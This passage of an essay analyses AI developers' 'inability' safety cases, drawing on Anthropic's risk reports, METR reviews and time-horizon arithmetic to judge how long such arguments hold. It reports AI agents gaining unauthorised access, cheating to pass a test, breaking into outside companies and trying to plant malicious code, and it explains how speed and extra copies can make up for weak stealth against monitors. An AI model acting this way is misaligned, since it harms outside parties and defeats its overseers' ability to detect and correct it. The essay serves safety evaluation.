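|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Escape or rogue deployment | The agents wanted to pass a test, and another company suffered much of the harm |
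| Training reinforced cheating by OpenAI's agents | Poisoned training data | No agent seems to have been trying to change a later model |
| Claude and Gemini broke into companies during security tests | None | The testers had asked for an attack and had left the internet connected by mistake |
| Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project | Back doors in code | The code was meant to help with the current task, not a later model |

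The pathways predicted several of the actions but mostly missed the motives and settings. Anthropic's threat model covers a model that tampers with the organisation it works for, but many of the victims here were outsiders. thezvi describes some of the pathways as almost cartoonishly villainous compared with what happened at OpenAI.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its list is meant to cover catastrophes and that none of these incidents was one. But according to thezvi, the company considered the incidents relevant enough to cite when it raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although its eight pathways don't deal directly with cyberattacks. It also retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

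An incomplete list of pathways can also affect what a company notices. Anthropic tells its monitors to look for several kinds of bad behaviour, including anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. thezvi suggests adding a category for behaviour the monitor can't explain. That seems sensible, since the first sign of an unlisted pathway might look odd rather than dangerous.

### How much ability a pathway requires

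Even if the list is complete, the developer may be wrong about how much skill each pathway takes. Stealth is the most important case, because all eight pathways seemed to require it. Yet some of the companies that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing, even though they weren't carefully operating in secret. How much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching, and in some cases nobody is watching.

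The required skill may also be higher than it appears. In the exercise where a METR researcher played a misaligned model inside Anthropic, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. A model that has to write down its reasoning would therefore have needed much more skill than he did to evade monitors that read it.

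Anthropic's February report also estimates how often a model would have to misbehave on each pathway. Anthropic expected that a model would need to make frequent, strategic choices about what to show officials and their advisers to distort government decisions. It had found no consistent tendency of that kind in Opus 4.6, so it considered the risk largely ruled out. The estimate seems reasonable for slowly changing a government's policy, but much less so for influencing a single urgent decision, because one misleading summary during a military crisis might be enough.

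Anthropic's view of escape has shifted too. In February, it thought escape by Opus 4.6 had relatively little potential to cause catastrophic harm compared with most other pathways. It suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. By August, it considered escape one of the two most likely routes to irreversible harm. Both judgements may be right, since the later report covers stronger models, but neither is based on a measurement of what an escaped model would need to cause a catastrophe.

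In February, Anthropic may also have set the required level for automated research too high. As METR objected, AI can greatly accelerate research without fully automating it.

### How strengths can make up for weaknesses

A developer usually tests each ability separately and sets a minimum for each. This works if a plan needs every ability at a fixed level. But a model can often use one ability to make up for another, so it could fall below one of the minimums and still carry out the plan.

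Speed, for example, can make up for poor stealth. If people have a 5% chance of noticing a model each day, its chance of finishing a 40-day operation unnoticed is about 13% (0.95^40). If it works ten times faster and finishes in four days, its chance rises to 81%, although it is no better at hiding and would score no higher on a test of stealth. To do equally well at the slower speed, it would have to cut the daily chance of detection to about 0.5%.

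Developers are also improving speed quickly, as GPT-6.2 Astra's faster break-ins to the Zero Energy network show.

Extra copies of a model can make up for poor reliability. A model that makes the right decision at each of twelve steps 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of completing all twelve. If five copies vote on each decision and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and the chance of completing all twelve steps rises to about 49%. Real copies make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Voting also requires a way to compare answers, and the extra copies might be easier to notice. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got further together than they could have alone.

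A developer can partly deal with this by testing whole plans instead of separate abilities, but that doesn't help with plans the testers never thought of.

### Harm without an attempt at power

All of these objections assume that a model tries to do harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no model does. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI gradually takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from a strike than one that depends on taxes from workers.

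Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI is hostile and no single advance in capabilities is transformative. Each step might look sensible. For example, a company that replaces a department with cheaper software is only doing what its competitors do. They think preventing such a catastrophe would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research.

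*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. The paper classifies the harm as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable", so developers have no fixed level of skill to test against. It also concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen in society, through how people integrate AI and whether everyone's economic needs are met.

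An inability argument can't rule out this kind of harm, because it shows only that a model would fail if it tried to take power, and this harm can happen without any such attempt. A developer could reasonably say that this is outside a safety case about misalignment, which addresses the danger of a model acting on aims that people would reject. But the developer then shouldn't present the result as evidence that its model can't contribute to a catastrophe at all.

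Outside assessments can have the same gap. METR limited its assessment of four AI companies to rogue deployments, so it didn't cover a model that undermines human control indirectly, for example by giving advice that makes people steadily more dependent on it. The narrow question let METR reach a clear answer, but that answer is weak evidence about whether people at those companies will still understand and direct the work in five years.

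Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. People might also resist through elections, strikes or laws long before they lost the power to do so. The process does depend on capability, since companies can't replace workers with software that does the job badly. But it depends on what AI systems in general can do, which a developer can't measure by testing one model.

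### A bottleneck shared by every route

Defenders of the inability argument don't need a complete list of pathways if every serious route requires the same ability and the model lacks it. There is good reason to think every route might, because nearly everyone would try to stop a catastrophe they saw coming, and a misaligned model would have to overcome that opposition whichever route it took. We would expect it to need strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of its opponents, which are the weak points METR found in early 2026.

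This reply is strong because it covers pathways that nobody has listed. Its weakness is that a model could get past opposition in several ways. The model could hide from people, act before they can respond, overpower them or persuade them that nothing is wrong, and only hiding requires stealth. For each of these, a developer would have to show that the model is bad at it or that something else makes it impossible.

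Gradual disempowerment is an exception to the reply, since people may not oppose changes that benefit them at the time. A model that causes harm within minutes is another. But for slow, deliberate and clearly harmful plans, an argument based on a shared bottleneck seems much more convincing than one based on a list of eight pathways.

### Setting thresholds below the likely requirement

A developer also doesn't have to know exactly how much capability a catastrophe requires. An engineer who isn't sure whether a bridge will fail at 80 tonnes or 120 can limit the load to 20. Similarly, a developer can set its capability threshold so low that a model below it would still be harmless even if the estimate were badly wrong.

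Anthropic's threshold for automated research is clearly meant to be far below the danger. In its August report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic worries most about AI research that compounds into something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold "effective scaleup within a year". The threshold is only a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic describes as a potential early warning, though the two figures measure different things.

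However, models reach a low threshold early, and METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have done so. The developer then has to stop, find a different argument or raise the threshold. thezvi expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some changes would be justified, but a company that raises the threshold each time a model reaches it has no safety margin left.

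A margin also protects only against errors in the estimate it applies to. If the real danger to a bridge is wind, lowering its weight limit from 80 tonnes to 20 does not make it safer.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A brilliant adviser whom nobody listens to is capable but has no power. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and an AI system would normally have to prove itself on less important work before anyone trusted it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can stay in control of even very capable AI systems by limiting what the systems can access and checking what they do.

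If they are right, a catastrophe requires something more than the abilities in the inability argument, which makes it less likely. But this extra requirement concerns affordances, so a developer can't determine whether it is met by testing the model's skill. Anthropic relied on a similar point in February, when it argued that governments adopt new technology slowly and so were unlikely to give Claude much influence over important decisions. It said that credible evidence of a major government relying heavily on Claude for such decisions would cast doubt on its assessment.

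The 2026 incidents are a partial counterexample. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents administrator access to a research cluster, but they got it by exploiting flaws. At least on computer networks, a capable enough agent can gain some power without being given it. It is much harder to see how an agent could take control of an army or a central bank this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that much of AI's power would come from people who choose to hand it over. They disagree about whether people will keep enough control as they do so. Tests of a single model can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on competition between companies, the law and how often people override the systems they use.

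### Testing a claimed requirement

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up AI research. Companies' claims are currently too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. She therefore considers it premature to focus on auditing safety cases. She wants companies and independent investigators to form hypotheses about risk, look for many kinds of evidence about them, and publish as much of it as possible.

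Cotra's point about precision applies to the first premise. "A catastrophe would require strong covert capabilities" is too vague to disprove. A more precise version that somebody could disprove would be "No agent that scores below 30% on this stealth test can keep a rogue deployment running here for a week."

One way to test whether a plan requires a particular ability is to give a red team everything a capable model might have except that ability, then see whether the plan still works. To test whether stealth is necessary, for instance, the team could work as fast as it liked but would have to leave all its records in plain view. A single success would show that the ability isn't required, at least in that setting. Failures would be weaker evidence that it is required, because the team might have missed the best strategy, and even if 60 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still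 be about 5%.

Developers could also test whether their arguments work for pathways they didn't plan for. One group would write the inability argument and design the safeguards using half of the known pathways. A second group would keep the other half secret from the first, then try them. This would give Anthropic the held-out test that thezvi thinks its eight pathways can't provide.

Ecologists have a method that could help to estimate how many pathways are missing. To count fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams could likewise list pathways without consulting each other:

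estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second) / number on both

If the teams list 20 and 15 pathways and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The teams have found 23 of them, so about two are missing. If only five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and half are missing. The teams would have to come from different backgrounds, because people who have read the same papers will think of the same pathways and make the combined list look more complete than it is.

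Finally, a developer can say in advance what would prove it wrong. Anthropic did some of this in February, with a table of findings that would undermine its assessment. One was that a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 could hide a lasting back door in the company's production code, even if somebody had told it to try. Another was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks. Opus 4.6 had scored 18% when a monitor could read its reasoning. The back-door condition is more useful because it describes part of an actual pathway to catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't explain how a 60% score relates to the capability a model would need to cause a catastrophe, so a model that scored 50% might already be capable enough.

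## How long the argument remains available

A developer can recognise when its inability argument has failed if it decides in advance what would count as failure. It also needs to estimate when this will happen, because a replacement argument takes time to build. Better monitoring, tighter permissions and evidence about the model's goals have to be ready before the model gains the ability it lacks today.

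### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

The table shows Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment over these ten months and the abilities that each assessment examined most closely.

| Published | Main models | Rating | Abilities in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Carrying out complex sabotage without detection |
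| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Hiding goals from testers, reasoning out of sight, long software tasks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Reasoning out of sight, keeping secrets, acting carefully and decisively |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Covert capabilities |

In the October pilot, Bowman and colleagues were only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 could not carry out complex sabotage reliably and unnoticed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the assessment to cover future models within a specified scope. An inability argument therefore lasts longer, but only while each new model is similar to the one Anthropic tested.

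By February, Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, with a full analysis whether or not it thought the model had reached the relevant threshold. It wanted to avoid relying on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The analysis still included claims of inability, such as that Opus 4.6 had limited ability at long software tasks.

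In April, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. We would expect this if much of the reassurance had come from models' limited capability, since safeguards have to make up for any reassurance lost as models become more capable.

The eight main claims in the August report don't include a separate one about long software tasks. The case for inability now rests mainly on the claim about covert capabilities and the argument that a model would have to get too many things right. Anthropic says these could fail if its models already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or if relevant capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

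The change from "very low" to "low" partly reflects what Anthropic had learned about models it was already using, so it is not a clean measure of how much more capable the models had become. Anthropic cited the break-ins during security tests, applied the higher rating to February as well, and wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The nearest equivalents for Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover particular abilities or short periods. Google DeepMind warned in April 2025 that inability cases might soon stop applying, but still relied on one for Gemini 3 Pro that November. METR's reassuring judgement about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only six months, ending in the first half of 2026. METR also assessed both companies' internal agents in its study of rogue deployments, but the study covered a single month.

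### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of the August report shows most clearly how much the case for low risk now depends on inability. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, though this was only a best guess. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but METR says the company redacted nothing and none of the conclusions changed before publication.

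Those who agree on the rating therefore disagree widely about the reasons for it, and those reasons determine how long the rating will hold. Suppose that limited capability cuts a risk to a hundredth, safeguards halve it, and alignment training halves it again, leaving 1/400 of the original risk. If a better model comes out and limited capability now only halves the risk, one eighth of the original risk remains. That is fifty times as much as before, although the safeguards and training are just as good. If safeguards had instead provided the hundredfold cut and limited capability had halved the risk, losing the protection from limited capability entirely would only have doubled the risk.

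Capability is also the one factor that the company is working hard to change in a way that weakens the argument. An AI developer makes money by releasing models that do longer and harder work with less supervision. Safeguards can become outdated too, but the company isn't trying to weaken them.

METR's conclusion covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time the review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

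### The lead time

If a harmful plan becomes feasible once a model's time horizon reaches a certain length, we can estimate how long the developer has left. If that length is *k* times today's horizon, and horizons double every *d* months, then:

lead time = d × log₂(k)

Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon) in about nine and a half months, and a work-year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. The table also shows the seven-month doubling time from METR's original data and a faster one of 2.5 months, which is a guess at how the rate might change with further acceleration.

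| Length of task | Doubling every 2.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 6.6 months | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 16 months | 22 months | 43 months |

The trend matters more than the exact threshold. A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but models would reach it only 13 months later on the current trend. Errors in the starting point matter even less. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would move every date in the middle column by about four months. The differences in doubling time across the same analyses would move the date for a work-month by less than a month.

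The same arithmetic applies to work where models are much weaker, such as operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software amount to a delay of only 19 to 24 months if both keep doubling every 3.6 months.

These dates are also too late, because they mark when a model succeeds half the time. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe has to stop relying on the argument before then. Today's best models have about a 1.4% chance of completing a work-month task if their failure rate is constant, and about a 13% chance if it declines as Hamilton found. If the developer wants to keep the chance below 10%, it can use the argument for about three more months under the first assumption and already can't use it under the second.

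There is also an error in the other direction, because a secret operation would be harder than one of METR's tasks of the same length. A 27-hour horizon for software therefore probably corresponds to a much shorter one for sabotage, though nobody has measured how much shorter.

### Lead time compared with the reporting schedule

In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. At the rate of METR's trend, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

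The evidence is also somewhat old by the time a report comes out. For the pilot, Anthropic mostly used evidence up to 20 August 2025 and published ten weeks later, on 28 October. The gap was shorter this year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives 14 August as the publication date of a report that covers the period up to 15 July. If the next report appears six months after that, the evidence readers have been relying on will by then be seven months old, and time horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

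A developer on this schedule should therefore claim inability only where its model falls short by a factor of at least four on the day the evidence ends. At a 50% success rate, a task that takes a work-month just meets this standard today, but one that takes a work-week doesn't. Anthropic publishes other assessments in the six months between its full reports, such as the April update and the system cards for new models. But these help only if the company checks whether each inability claim still holds, instead of citing the last full report.

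A time limit can solve part of this problem. METR limited its judgement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to six months, so readers knew when to stop relying on it. When horizons were doubling every seven months, they grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At the current rate they grow by a factor of 3.2 in that time, so a developer that wants the same margin would have to shorten the limit to about three months.

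### Forecasts of automated research

All these lead times assume a steady doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time itself may shrink.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The forecasters all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers who had no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, the argument that models can't plan, or can't do research alone, would remain available for about another year.

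The group's main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

The group then tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI systems choose research directions gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

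The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused much of the gain. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt such errors would change the main conclusions.

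The forecasting group Sentinel has also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If Amodei is right, Anthropic may have less than a year in which it can argue that its models are unable to spread beyond its control.

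Forecasts of AI progress are too unstable to be a good basis for scheduling safeguards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, the group wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had become only slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident, but it revised them sharply in November. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the August forecast would have lost much of its preparation time in a single quarter.

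### Grounds for a slower view

The fast trend may not last. The post *METR time horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It predicts this because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, will by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can easily spend ten times as much on something that takes up 1% of its budget, but not on something that takes up half.

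Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figures show no sign of the slowdown yet. If growth fell back to threefold a year, models would take about 20 months to reach a work-month instead of nine and a half.

It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside programming and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration, which seems to have begun with the first reasoning models in 2024. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because they are harder to train on with reinforcement learning. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of such a task, since it may take a long time to learn whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised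 that METR found models falling short on open-ended work.

This seems the best reason to doubt the earliest forecasts, since a superhuman researcher would need good judgement as well as the ability to write good code. It gives less reason to expect the inability argument to last, because some pathways to catastrophe consist mainly of work that a computer can check. For example, a model that writes a back door can test whether it works.

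### Why some parts of the argument may last longer

Developers train models directly on software, hacking exercises and experiments with measurable results, so claims of inability in these areas tend to fail first. The ability to keep a secret operation going for weeks during an investigation may lag well behind programming, because developers don't train models to do it.

A model's ability to hide sabotage may not improve steadily. Unskilled saboteurs often give themselves away through carelessness, such as leaving a file behind or telling inconsistent stories. Developers are trying to make their models less careless, which could also make the models much better at hiding sabotage, even without any training in deception.

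A company can make stealth harder for a model by improving its monitoring, but it can't make a given program harder to write. The claim that a model can't evade monitoring could therefore hold for longer than other inability claims, although the longer it depends on improvements in monitoring, the more it becomes a control argument.

A developer may lose its evidence that a model lacks an ability before the model gains that ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. The models may still have been unable to replace researchers, but Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show it. A safety case needs both the inability and evidence of it, so the argument is available only until one of them is lost.

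How long the whole argument lasts depends on how the pathways combine. A single pathway stays closed until the model gains the last of the abilities it requires. The whole case holds only until the first pathway opens:

lifetime of the case = the shortest, over all pathways, of (the longest time until the model gains any ability that pathway requires)

Suppose a model will be able to hide a small change in code in three months, manage a month-long project in nine, and survive an investigation in eighteen. A lasting rogue deployment requires all three abilities, so inability rules it out for eighteen months. A back door requires only the first, so the case as a whole fails after three months. The developer then needs monitoring, code review or evidence about the model's goals to deal with back doors. It can still rely on inability to rule out lasting rogue deployments for another fifteen months,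 provided the back doors don't make those deployments easier.
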